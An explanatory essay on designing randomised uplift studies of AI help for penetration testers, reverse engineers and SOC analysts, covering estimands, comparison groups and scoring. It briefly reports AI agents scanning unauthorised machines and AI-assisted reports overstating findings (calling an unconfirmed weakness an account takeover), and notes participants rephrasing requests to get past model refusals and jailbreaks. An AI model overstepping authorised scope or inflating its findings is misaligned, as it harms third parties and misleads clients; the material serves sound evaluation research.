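# Measuring how much AI assistance improves the work of security professionals

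## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study estimates how much access to an AI tool changes people's performance at a task. Researchers give the tool to some people and withhold it from others, set everyone the same work, and compare the results. The method is new to cybersecurity. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues discussed 16 such studies with people who had run them. Six were on biology and biological risk, the largest group, and the other ten were spread across several fields, including cybersecurity. Employers need these studies to learn whether an AI tool makes their security staff better, while governments and AI developers need to know whether the same tool makes attackers more dangerous.

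Suppose a penetration tester, someone a company pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, finds six flaws in a day of working with an AI assistant. We can't tell from that count alone whether the assistant helped. Without it, the same tester might have found two flaws, or six, or even eight, since checking an assistant's false leads takes time.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on this question with 40 people. They paired participants with similar testing experience, randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI, and gave everyone eight hours on an identical copy of a network. Participants with AI averaged 15.3 verified findings and those without it averaged 5.6, so the estimated uplift on that task is 9.7 findings. However, a participant without AI had the highest severity-weighted score, 158, while the best participant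 with AI scored 135. Comparing only these two people would have wrongly suggested that AI reduced performance.

### Two results for one person

In statistics, each person has two potential outcomes for a given task: Y(1), the result with the tool, and Y(0), the result without it. The effect of the tool on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a tester who has spent a day attacking a network with an assistant can't go back and attack it for the first time without one. Researchers instead estimate the average treatment effect, which is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across a group.

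Take four invented testers, and suppose for a moment that both results were visible for each.

| Tester | Flaws found without the tool, Y(0) | Flaws found with the tool, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Carla | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Dev | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | +2 |

The true average effect is two flaws, but a real researcher sees only one of the two results in each row. Suppose Ana and Carla are randomly assigned the tool. They produce 6 and 8 flaws, an average of 7, while Ben and Dev, without it, produce 5 and 4, an average of 4.5. The estimated effect is 2.5, which is close. But there are six ways to choose two people from four, and the other five give estimates of −1, 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 5. This spread is why a trial needs far more than four people. The six estimates average exactly 2, so although any one of them can be wrong, random assignment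 does not systematically overstate or understate the effect.

Without random assignment, the estimate can be biased. If the two strongest testers, Ben and Carla, choose to use the tool, the estimate is 5, more than double the true effect, because the researcher has attributed their skill to the tool. If a manager gives the tool to the two weakest, Ana and Dev, the estimate is −1 and a helpful tool looks harmful. Surveys that compare AI users with non-users have this problem regardless of sample size.

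The tool makes Carla's performance slightly worse, but no trial of this design could show that, because it would record her result either with the tool or without it, not both. Researchers can instead compare groups, such as experienced testers and beginners, to see whether the average effect differs between them.

This arithmetic assumes that "with the tool" and "without the tool" are each clearly defined. Paskov and colleagues found that AI makes both harder to define, because developers update their models during studies and AI is now so widespread in everyday software that "without" is hard to define and harder to enforce. The estimate also depends on what the people without the tool are allowed to use instead, such as a search engine or an older assistant.

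### The jobs, and what a good result is in each

In these formulas, Y is how well someone did the job, and what counts as doing well varies a good deal across security jobs.

Penetration testers map what a network exposes, guess where it is weak, try an attack, and use any access they gain to repeat the process further in. Then they check how much damage an intruder could do and write up their findings. The client wants serious weaknesses, with evidence that each is real. A long report padded with trivial findings is a poor result, and so is an impressive break-in on a machine the client never authorised them to touch. Acting outside the agreed scope is known as overreach.

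A reverse engineer works out what a compiled program does from its machine instructions, without the source code. The work succeeds if the explanation is correct and detailed enough for its purpose, such as finding a flaw or making another program work with this one. Malware analysts apply the same skill to hostile software, often during an attack. To respond, their colleagues need to know how the program survives a restart, which servers it contacts, and what traces it leaves on an infected machine. A fluent explanation that gets one of these facts wrong can misdirect the whole response, so accuracy matters at least as much as speed.

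Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, work through a queue of alerts that monitoring software raises all day. Most of the alerts are harmless, and the analyst's central task is triage, deciding quickly which ones are real threats. An analyst who escalates every alert misses no attacks but filters out none of the harmless alerts. Closing alerts quickly looks productive until one of them turns out to be a real intrusion.

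Threat hunters look for intruders that no alert has revealed. A hunter who suspects that someone is logging in with an administrator's stolen password might search months of records for signs of it, because monitoring software would treat those logins as ordinary work. Threat hunting is the hardest of the jobs to score because the right answer on a clean network is "nothing found", and a careless hunter will report that too.

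### Puzzles, ranges, assistants and agents

Researchers rarely test people on live company systems. Many use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security puzzles in which the player must break something to recover a hidden string of text, called the flag. Recovering it proves that the player succeeded, so scoring is easy. Others build a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or AI systems can carry out a whole attack, from first contact with the target to the final goal.

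The choice matters because a CTF challenge leaves out much of what professionals do. Yu and colleagues point out that it takes place in a self-contained environment where the designer has already set the goal and the test of success. On an open-ended job, the tester must decide which weaknesses to pursue, when the evidence is strong enough to report, and where the authorised scope ends. An AI tool might help greatly with CTF challenges and little with those decisions, or the reverse.

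The AI tools also vary. A chat assistant answers questions and drafts code, and the person runs every command. An agent is an AI model connected to software such as a command line or a web browser, and it chooses each step itself after looking at the outcome of the last. A trial of a chat assistant therefore measures a rather different kind of help from a trial of an agent. Among 159 people who had used AI for penetration testing in the past year, Yu and colleagues found that 54.1% relied mainly on general coding agents and only 8.8% on chat. They recruited through security communities and personal contacts, so keen users are probably over-represented, but the gap is wide. Their experiment used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. All 20 people who had it began by handing it the entire job, then spent the day steering, correcting and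 restraining it.

### Why a model's score is not an estimate of uplift

Most published figures on AI and hacking come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a model attempts with no person involved. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 Google model, solved 11 of 50 security challenges, including 1 of the 12 hardest. Because the test included no users and no comparison with the same work done without the model, the score doesn't show what the model would do for a professional who could already solve those 11 unaided, or whether a half-right answer on one of the other 39 would have given a skilled person the missing hint.

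An agent's results when it works alone can differ widely from the uplift it gives people. Yu and colleagues also ran their agent alone, on the same network and under the same limits as their participants. It made 22 findings, more than the average of either human group. That was 16.4 more than the unaided participants averaged, whereas participants who had the agent averaged 9.7 more. The agent's score would therefore overstate the uplift in findings, but it would understate the uplift in depth of attack. The agent alone never got beyond the outer, internet-facing part of the network, yet 13 of the 20 assisted participants made findings on internal machines, against 3 of the 20 without AI. A single run is weak evidence of how the agent usually performs, but the two discrepancies are large and in opposite directions, so no simple correction could turn the agent's score into an uplift figure.

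Evaluators often add a human baseline, meaning the performance of people on the same test, to show how the model's score compares with a person's. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends baselines because without one a reader can't tell whether 10% is a strong score or a poor one. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) makes this kind of comparison. Its results bear on whether an agent could replace a tester, but they don't show how much the agent would help a tester who used it. Baselines also vary in quality, and *Position*, a paper that checked 115 of them against a list of good practices, judged current methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure reliably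 how models and people differ.

In a red-team exercise, experts probe an AI model to find out what it can do and whether they can defeat its safeguards. (Security professionals also use the term for a mock attack on an organisation.) The aim is to find the worst that a capable and determined person can get out of the model. One success is enough to establish that, but it doesn't show what a typical user would gain.

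Expert judgement about a model's usefulness can be mistaken for an estimate of uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to break a cyberattack into separate tasks and rate language models on each against expert performance. It concluded that the models of the time might make a novice more capable on a limited number of tasks. The institute noted that the assessment had no baseline of people working without a model. The assessment therefore gave an opinion about Y(1), in the notation above, but did not measure Y(0).

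Only the randomised trial answers the question raised by the tester who found six flaws, because it is the only design that assigns the tool by chance. It is slower and more expensive than a benchmark, but its appeal has grown as models approach the top of many benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, notes that uplift studies can offer tests that are harder and closer to the real risk.

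### One word with several meanings

"Uplift" is best read as the change in a person's performance that access to an AI tool causes. This change can be zero or negative, although the word implies that the tool helps. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer and cite a trial that found no improvement from AI. The AI Safety Institute warned in 2024 that language models were wrong often enough that they might leave a novice less capable than before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the word can bias how researchers design, analyse and report their studies. It recommends "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction, but "uplift" remains in common use.

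Institutions define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) uses the term for any increase in human performance from AI access, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. For the AI Safety Institute, an uplift evaluation measured how much AI helped bad actors with harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and at larger scale. A trial that counts only how many participants succeed could miss throughput uplift.

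Some developers define uplift in terms of harm. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale, relative to a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without, and assesses it by the speed, scale and depth of real attacks. One intruder in its case studies went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Nobody observed Y(0), the time that intruder would have needed without AI, so investigators have to judge the uplift in such a case.

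The 9.7 extra findings in the experiment by Yu and colleagues are clearly uplift in RAND's sense. In Google's sense, they are at most one input to an estimate, because the harm would also depend on who used such a tool, against whom, and how well the victims defended themselves. Even a developer that ties its thresholds to trials may not state how large the effect must be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for this omission. The company promises uplift studies that compare attackers with and without the model and sets the limit at "material uplift", but never states how much uplift is material.

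## Deciding whose performance is compared with what

A developer that promises to act on "material uplift" has to decide what to measure before it sets a threshold. Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. In an uplift study, researchers define the estimand by specifying whose performance they want to measure, with which tool, compared with what, on what task and within what time. Changing any of these can change the result, even if the AI model stays the same.

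The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of people who can break into a certain practice network within a day. "Safeguards" are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

| | No AI | Last year's assistant | New agent, safeguards on | New agent, safeguards reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Professionals | 60% | 75% | 80% | 85% |

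This table gives eight uplift figures for the new agent, all correct. The smallest is 5 percentage points, for professionals who move from last year's assistant to the new agent with its safeguards on. The largest is 35 points, for novices who move from no AI to the agent with reduced safeguards. Even which group gains more compared with no AI depends on the safeguards. Professionals gain more when the safeguards are on (20 points against 15), but novices gain more when they are reduced (35 against 25).

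### The people

Security studies recruit novices, technically trained people from other fields (such as programmers), working professionals, and occasionally elite specialists. The same tool can help these groups in different ways. A novice may need it to explain what a port scan is, while a specialist benefits only if it saves time or suggests something she would have missed.

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, tested 24 novice and 24 expert reverse engineers with and without AI. With AI, novices came to understand a program about 98% faster, while experts showed no detectable change. The novices' figure would therefore badly mislead a firm that employs only experts.

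A trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute shows the same pattern, though less clearly. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people attack chains, each a sequence of steps from first contact with a target to the final goal. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could account for the difference between the two groups.

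Readers of defensive studies also need to check who took part. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that non-experts working with a language model raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer network intrusions. This result is useful to a company that trains beginners, but it is weak evidence of how much a model would help an analyst who has sorted alerts for five years.

Even a trial of professionals may provide little evidence about the best of them. Yu and colleagues sorted their 40 penetration testers into four levels of experience, with 32 in the middle two. Only six, three with AI and three without, had the most extensive real-world experience. The average result therefore describes solid working testers, and an estimate for the top level would compare just three people with three others.

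Researchers who study attackers can't recruit the people they most want to know about. Paskov and colleagues found that these studies use students, professionals or other experts as stand-ins, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real adversaries. A hired tester works alone for a day on a target that someone else chose, whereas a criminal can try a thousand companies and attack the weakest, and a state operator may have months, private tools and a team. We also don't know whether using stand-ins makes the measured uplift too high or too low. Professionals are probably more skilled than most criminals, which would tend to shrink the uplift if beginners gain most, but they are also better at spotting an assistant's mistakes, which could increase it.

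### Measuring skill

If uplift depends on skill, the study has to measure skill, and the usual measures all have faults. Years of experience are easy to collect, but ten years of running the same scanner may teach less than two years of varied work. Past findings, such as published vulnerabilities, are real achievements, but much of what professionals find is confidential. Certificates vary in how their exams test skill. The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) exam requires candidates to break into machines, whereas some others rely on multiple-choice questions.

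A timed pre-test comes closest to what the researcher needs because everyone attempts the same work under the same conditions, but it is expensive. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* describes a project that screened 269 candidates to find 61 qualified participants, and compares the OSCP with a purpose-built CTF test as screening methods.

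Self-rating is easy to collect but is a weak measure of skill. People judge themselves against the colleagues they know, so the star of a university hacking club may wrongly choose "expert" and a junior employee of a specialist firm may wrongly choose "novice". Basque and colleagues relied on self-rating but checked it. Their experts reported an average of six years' experience, compared with two for the novices, and without AI they scored 4.79 out of 8 for understanding, compared with 3.12. As the researchers acknowledge, this shows only that these experts were more skilled than these novices, not how they rank among reverse engineers generally.

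Skill at using AI is separate from security expertise. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to AI would probably gain little from it, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning. In a one-day trial, an expert malware analyst who has never used an agent could look like someone agents can't help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends measuring both security expertise and familiarity with AI before participants learn which group they are in, because spending eight hours with a capable agent may change how a participant rates her own ability.

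### The tool

A model's name does not fully describe the tool, because the software around the model determines what it can see and do. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) had nine models analyse compiled programs without human help. When the researchers supplied the complete code, translated into a more readable form, instead of making the models fetch it piece by piece, the openly downloadable models improved substantially, but the leading commercial models did not change significantly. A trial that paired one of the weaker models with poor software would underestimate what that model could do for a user.

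The amount of AI usage a study allows also affects what it measures. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the heaviest user of the agent consumed 35 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as the lightest, and heavier users tended to score higher. The extra usage may not have caused the higher scores, but capping everyone at the lightest user's level would have meant testing a more limited form of assistance.

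The definition should also cover training. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse two questions: how well people use AI for a task now, and how well they would use a newly released model after a few years of practice. A trial without training addresses the first. Training participants beforehand moves the estimate towards the second, though a few hours can't reproduce years of practice.

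Finally, an estimate of AI's effect remains valid for the tools tested but may not hold for later ones. RAND's trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and RAND published the results in May. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the AI available in April had made offensive capabilities much more widely accessible than the 2025 models did.

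### Safeguards on or off

In the RAND trial, the models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up attempts. Their results therefore reflect both the models' knowledge of hacking and the participants' patience and skill at rephrasing requests. Measuring the two together is appropriate for estimating what ordinary users get from the product.

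Testing a model with its safeguards on is the wrong choice if the aim is to estimate what the model could contribute to an attack. Such a trial captures only the workarounds its participants find in the time allowed, and someone may later publish a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report which safeguards were active during a test, and notes the concern that results only from tests with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

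Researchers can get the other figure by using either a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which usually requires the developer's cooperation, or a model that seldom refuses. Yu and colleagues used the second kind, choosing their configuration partly because it could support authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. Their estimate of 9.7 extra findings is therefore closer to a reduced-safeguards figure, and testers using an equally capable model that refused more often might have gained less.

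Running both versions in one trial also shows how much the safeguards reduce each group's uplift. Suppose the professionals in the invented table were defenders. The safeguards would then cut novice attackers' uplift from 35 points to 15 but professional defenders' uplift only from 25 to 20, which would give the developer a reason to keep the safeguards. If they instead hindered defenders as much as attackers, the developer might do better to offer verified defenders a less restricted version.

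### The comparison

Studies differ widely in what they let the comparison group use. According to Paskov and colleagues, some limit it to internet search or other non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or alternative software. A researcher who gives the group web search and standard security tools should list those tools and say whether web search includes the AI-written answers that search engines now display above their results.

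Among working testers, a no-AI comparison is becoming artificial, since 95% of those who answered the survey by Yu and colleagues had used AI for the job within a year. Such comparisons may also become harder to run, as they have in software development. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found that early-2025 tools made experienced open-source developers about 19% slower. In August 2025 it began a new trial, again choosing at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. This time more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding some tasks from the trial for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

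The new data suggested that AI reduced completion time by 18% among returning developers and by 4% among new ones, but neither reduction was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considers both figures likely underestimates, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. A security trial that gives everyone a fixed task prevents participants from withholding tasks, but the keenest AI users may still decline to take part. Those who do take part may instead make the benefit of AI look too large. A tester who has built her routine around an agent may do worse on a day without it than if she had never relied on one, and part of her measured uplift would then reflect that handicap.

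The natural alternative is to let the comparison group keep the tools they already use, or give everyone in it last year's model. Either way, the study estimates what the new tool adds, which is what a buyer wants to know. But a series of such studies can obscure how much performance has changed over several years. If each annual model adds 8 points to novices' success rate over the one before, five successive studies will each report a gain of only 8 points, although the total gain is 40. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

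A no-AI comparison is still the right one for measuring that total. It also suits a safety threshold defined against a no-AI baseline, as Google's is, and work where AI is not allowed. A third of the AI users surveyed by Yu and colleagues said that data and compliance restrictions, such as rules against sharing a client's information, limited their use of AI. For a tester whose contract includes such restrictions, the real alternative is working without AI.

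The main decisions that rely on uplift figures require different comparisons. One of these decisions concerns a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

| Decision | People | Tool | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a company buy an assistant for its security staff? | Staff at the company's own skill levels | As sold, safeguards on | The tools they already use |
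| Should a developer put a new model on general sale? | Stand-ins for likely attackers, at several skill levels | Safeguards on, and also reduced | Models and tools attackers can already get |
| Should a developer publish a model's weights? | The same stand-ins | Safeguards reduced | Models already free to download |
| Should verified defenders get a less restricted version? | Working professionals | Safeguards reduced | The same model with safeguards on |
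| How far has AI as a whole changed the threat? | Stand-ins for likely attackers | Best available, safeguards reduced | No AI |

### Task and time

Uplift measured on one task can't be assumed to hold for others. In a competition run by the training company Hack The Box, for example, the advantage of teams with AI peaked at 3.89 times on challenges of medium difficulty. Measured uplift also depends on the time limit. Suppose a tester needs ten hours to finish a task alone and five with an agent. Under an eight-hour limit, she succeeds only with the agent. Under a four-hour limit she fails either way, and under a twelve-hour limit she succeeds either way, so a study that counts only completions would find no uplift at those two limits, even though the agent halves the time she needs.

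The time limit should therefore match the decision the study is meant to inform. A day is realistic for some paid tests and much SOC work, but a patient attacker can take longer. Aguirre and colleagues found that, among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technically trained participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. If speed gains of that size are real, a longer session could reduce the uplift in completions even though the tool is just as useful.

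### Choosing the conditions

The simplest design compares people working without AI (human-only) to people working with it (assisted). This can estimate the total effect of access to AI, but it can't show whether that effect required the newest model.

Adding a group with an older model answers that question. This group can also replace the human-only group if professionals refuse to work without AI. But the difference in effect between two models is usually smaller than between AI and no AI, so the study needs more people to detect it. If a researcher can recruit only 60 professionals, adding a third group shrinks each group from 30 people to 20. If the budget allows all three groups, the study can measure both how much the new model adds over the older one and the total effect of using AI rather than none, which also guards against the boiling-frog problem.

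An agent-alone condition needs no extra participants. It lets researchers test whether a person still improves on what the agent can do alone, as well as whether the agent helps the person. Researchers can run it years later if they keep the tasks and the marking scheme. Doria and colleagues did this with the two programs that Basque's participants had analysed, giving each of nine models five attempts at each program. By the study's statistical test, three of the models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, performed at most one point below the top human analysts on both programs.

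But Basque's participants had used much older models, such as GPT-4o, so the later results can't show what a reverse engineer would add to GPT-5.5 Pro or gain from it. Measuring that requires the assisted and agent-alone conditions to use the same model, software and budget, as they did in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

### Writing the estimand down

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a one-sentence form for reporting results, with slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the period. It warns that a claim which won't fit the form usually goes further than the evidence. A similar sentence, written before the study begins, makes the researchers commit to every choice above:

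> The study estimates the average change in **[outcome]** when **[people, with their measured skill]** have access to **[model version, software, budget, training and safeguards]** rather than **[comparison]**, on **[task]**, within **[time]**.

For an attacker, with a decision about publishing weights in mind, it might read:

> The participants are computing graduates who failed a basic hacking pre-test. They have five days to reach the customer database on a simulated company network. The comparison measures the average change in the percentage who succeed when they have access to the new model rather than the best model already free to download. Both models run in the same coding agent, and access to the new model comes with $200 of usage, two hours' training and reduced safeguards.

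For a defender, with a purchase in mind:

The comparison measures how much SOC analysts' average error score changes when they have access to the new assistant rather than the one their employer already provides. The analysts have two to five years' experience and a passing pre-test score. They get the new assistant as sold, with safeguards on and a week's practice. The test consists of 80 past alerts with known answers, to be completed within a four-hour shift, and one missed attack counts as much as 20 false alarms in the error score.

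## Choosing tasks and scoring the work

The SOC study described above uses past alerts with known answers, partly because they are easy to mark. Software can score 80 verdicts in seconds, whereas a day of open-ended penetration testing produces reports that experts have to check claim by claim. But a test that is easy to mark may leave out the part of the job where AI helps or harms most. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an outcome may cover only the part of the work that a model makes easier, and that AI can raise scores by making answers longer or more fluent. In either case, scores would rise without anyone getting better at the job.

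### Six kinds of task

| Task | Realism | Cost | Ease of scoring | Risk that the model has seen the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single CTF challenge | Low | Low | Very easy | High if published, low if new |
| Staged attack chain | Medium | Medium to high | Easy, by step reached | Low if built for the study |
| Open-ended penetration test | High | High | Hard | Low for the network, higher for known flaws in its software |
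| Unknown binary (a compiled program without its source code) | Medium to high | Medium | Moderate, with an answer key | Low if new, high for famous malware |
| Alert queue | Medium to high | Medium | Easy once experts have labelled the alerts | Low for private alerts, high for public datasets |
| Hunt through recorded logs | Medium to high | Medium to high | Moderate | Low for private logs, high for public datasets |

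A researcher can give each participant a dozen CTF challenges in a day and let software check the flags. However, players publish solutions to popular challenges. A model's training data may include them, or an agent with web access may find them, and the study would then measure how well the tool retrieves answers.

An attack chain joins several such problems. The participant might break into a web server, find a password there, use it to log in to an internal machine, and copy a database. This tests whether people can use one success to achieve the next, but along a route the designer chose. An open-ended penetration test lets participants choose their own route, which is closer to real work but gives the researcher no flag to check.

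For reverse engineering, researchers can write and compile their own program, so they know what every part does and can prepare an answer key. Basque and colleagues built two such programs for their trial and balanced them for size, complexity and difficulty, according to a summary from EURECOM, a French research institute that took part. Real malware would be more realistic, but security companies publish detailed analyses of well-known samples, which could give away the answers.

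Recorded alerts and logs give every participant identical evidence, but a recorded intruder can't react when an analyst locks an account. The answer key may also be incomplete. If a threat hunter reports an intrusion that the researchers didn't plant, the report may be a mistake or the intrusion may be real, so someone has to investigate before marking the answer wrong.

Yu and colleagues tested whether their model already knew their practice network. They gave it the scenario's exact name and the address of the entry point, then asked six questions about details they had withheld, and it got none right. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, though a model could still have partial memories that emerge only during an attack. Knowledge of published flaws in real software is not the same problem, because a model would also have that knowledge in a real attack.

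Tasks familiar to the model can inflate a result even without a leak. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) discuss an earlier trial in which AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a basic web server. They point out that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the model's training data.

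### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A study can't detect much difference on a task that almost everyone completes (a ceiling effect) or that almost nobody completes (a floor effect). Suppose 100 testers attempt the same four-step attack chain, half of them with AI. These invented figures give the percentage who complete each step.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the web server | 94% | 98% |
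| Gain administrator rights on it | 50% | 76% |
| Reach an internal machine | 10% | 30% |
| Copy the customer database | 0% | 2% |

The large differences between people working with and without AI are in the middle steps of the task, so researchers who score only the first or the final step will miss them. Nearly everyone completes the first step anyway, so the gap there is only 4 points. If the researchers score only the final step, they will compare one success with none and conclude that AI barely matters.

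Partial credit captures progress on individual steps. With one point per step, the average score is 1.54 without AI (0.94 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0) and 2.06 with it. But this method treats every step as equally valuable, and a tester who gets stuck on the second step can't show what she could do on the third. In some designs, researchers solve the second problem by giving stuck participants the missing password after a set time and recording that they needed it. Researchers also have to decide in advance how to credit someone who finds a shortcut and skips a step, or the most inventive tester may receive a low score.

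Another solution is to set several separate tasks of graded difficulty. This is especially useful when a study compares skill levels, because floors and ceilings can create false differences between groups. If professionals already solve 95% of the tasks without AI, they can gain at most 5 percentage points, while novices who start at 20% can gain 80. Researchers might then conclude that AI mainly helps beginners, when the tasks were just too easy for professionals to show a larger gain. A ceiling probably doesn't explain why Basque and colleagues detected no gain among the experts they tested, since those experts scored well below the maximum without AI.

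Researchers can find most of these problems with a pilot, a small trial run that includes people at every skill level, both with and without AI. A reasonable target is for 30% to 50% of unaided participants to succeed, which leaves room for AI to improve performance or harm it. The pilot should use the same model as the main study. If researchers switch to a stronger model after the pilot, the assisted group may score near the maximum even if the pilot's assisted group did not, so it helps to have harder tasks in reserve.

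### What to measure

Completion is the simplest outcome to measure, but someone who was one command away from success gets the same score as someone who never started. Time to completion is more sensitive, but researchers know only that participants who didn't finish would have needed longer than the session allowed.

For an open-ended penetration test, the obvious outcome to measure is the number of valid findings, perhaps weighted by severity. These figures may not show how far the tester got into the network, so Yu and colleagues also measured breadth, the number of machines on which a tester made at least one finding. Working alone, their agent never got past the outer network, but it scored 76 severity points, more than the average of about 66 for people who had its help. A company worried about intruders reaching its customer records would care more about how far the attack got than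 about the points.

Depth of understanding matters most in reverse engineering, and researchers can measure it by checking an analyst's account of a program against an answer key. Counting the analyst's annotations, such as comments and names, is a poor substitute. In the trial by Basque and colleagues, participants with AI produced about 66% more annotations, but EURECOM reports that only those written by people, not by the model, correlated with better understanding.

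False positives and missed threats are the two basic errors in triage and threat hunting, and penetration testers also make both. Missed flaws are harder to count in a penetration test because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a realistic network. Researchers can pool all the participants' findings, as Yu and colleagues did, but the pooled list will still omit any flaw that everyone overlooked.

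Scope violations need a counting rule because an agent can contact hundreds of unauthorised machines with one command. Yu and colleagues counted each operation against an unauthorised machine as one violation, and each scan of an unauthorised section of the network as one, however many machines it covered. One agent can still account for most of the violations, so a study should also report how many participants went out of scope. It should keep violations separate from the main score so that testers can't offset an attack on a third party's server by finding more flaws in the client's.

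Report quality is the hardest outcome to define. One practical test is whether an engineer who has only the report can reproduce the flaw and fix it. Some AI-assisted reports in the experiment by Yu and colleagues would have failed this test. One named the wrong machine as the source of stolen passwords. In another case, the model described a suspected weakness in a password-reset page as an account takeover, although nobody had managed to reset a password.

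When a study measures many outcomes, at least one is likely to make the tool look better by chance, so the researchers should choose a main outcome before they see any results.

### Precision and recall in triage

Two quantities describe an analyst's errors in triage:

> Precision = real threats flagged ÷ everything flagged
>
> Recall = real threats flagged ÷ all real threats

Low precision wastes colleagues' time on false alarms, and low recall lets attacks get through. Suppose an analyst has to sort 1,000 emails that employees reported as suspicious, and 20 of them are malicious. The table gives invented results for her work with and without an AI assistant.

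| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Emails flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Malicious emails flagged | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms | 32 | 6 |
| Malicious emails missed | 2 | 6 |
| Precision | 36% | 70% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Correct verdicts | 96.6% | 98.8% |

With the assistant, the analyst finishes four hours sooner, her precision nearly doubles, and more of her verdicts are correct, but she misses three times as many malicious emails. The extra misses barely affect her percentage of correct verdicts because 980 of the 1,000 emails are harmless. An analyst who dismissed every email unread would score 98%.

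Whether the assistant is worth using depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. The assistant prevents 26 false alarms but causes four extra misses, so it increases the total harm from errors if one miss does more harm than 6.5 false alarms. Under the rule in the SOC example above, which counts a miss as 20 false alarms, the error score rises from 72 to 126. A single productivity figure would hide the extra misses, so a manager should weigh them against the four hours saved.

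The proportion of threats in the test also affects the result. With only 20 malicious emails, each one changes recall by 5 percentage points, so researchers often include more threats than an analyst would normally see. This makes precision look better than it would be at work. If the unaided analyst made errors at the same rates on 1,000 emails, 500 of them malicious, she would flag 450 threats and about 16 harmless emails, and her precision would rise from 36% to about 97%. Researchers who add threats should recalculate precision for the proportion found in real work. Analysts who notice how common attacks are in the test may also become quicker to flag emails.

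### Scoring open-ended findings

Researchers have to turn the claims in a penetration tester's report into a numerical score. Counting the claims could be misleading, because an AI assistant could easily describe one flaw in three ways. Becker and colleagues describe a similar problem in software trials that count lines of code or submitted changes. AI can increase both by writing longer code or splitting one job into several changes, without getting more work done.

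Yu and colleagues split each report into individual claims and merged any that had the same target address, point of attack and result. They then accepted a claim only if the evidence demonstrated it and it was meaningful independently of the others. For example, a tester who already had access to a database got no extra credit for copying more data out of it.

After merging duplicates, the experts judged 411 claims from the participants with AI and 139 from those without. They rejected 25.5% of the AI group's claims and, based on the published averages, about 19% of the other group's. Counting every claim would have raised the estimated uplift from 9.7 findings per person to 13.6. The experts also had almost three times as many claims to check from the AI group, and a company that counted only its testers' hours would miss this extra work.

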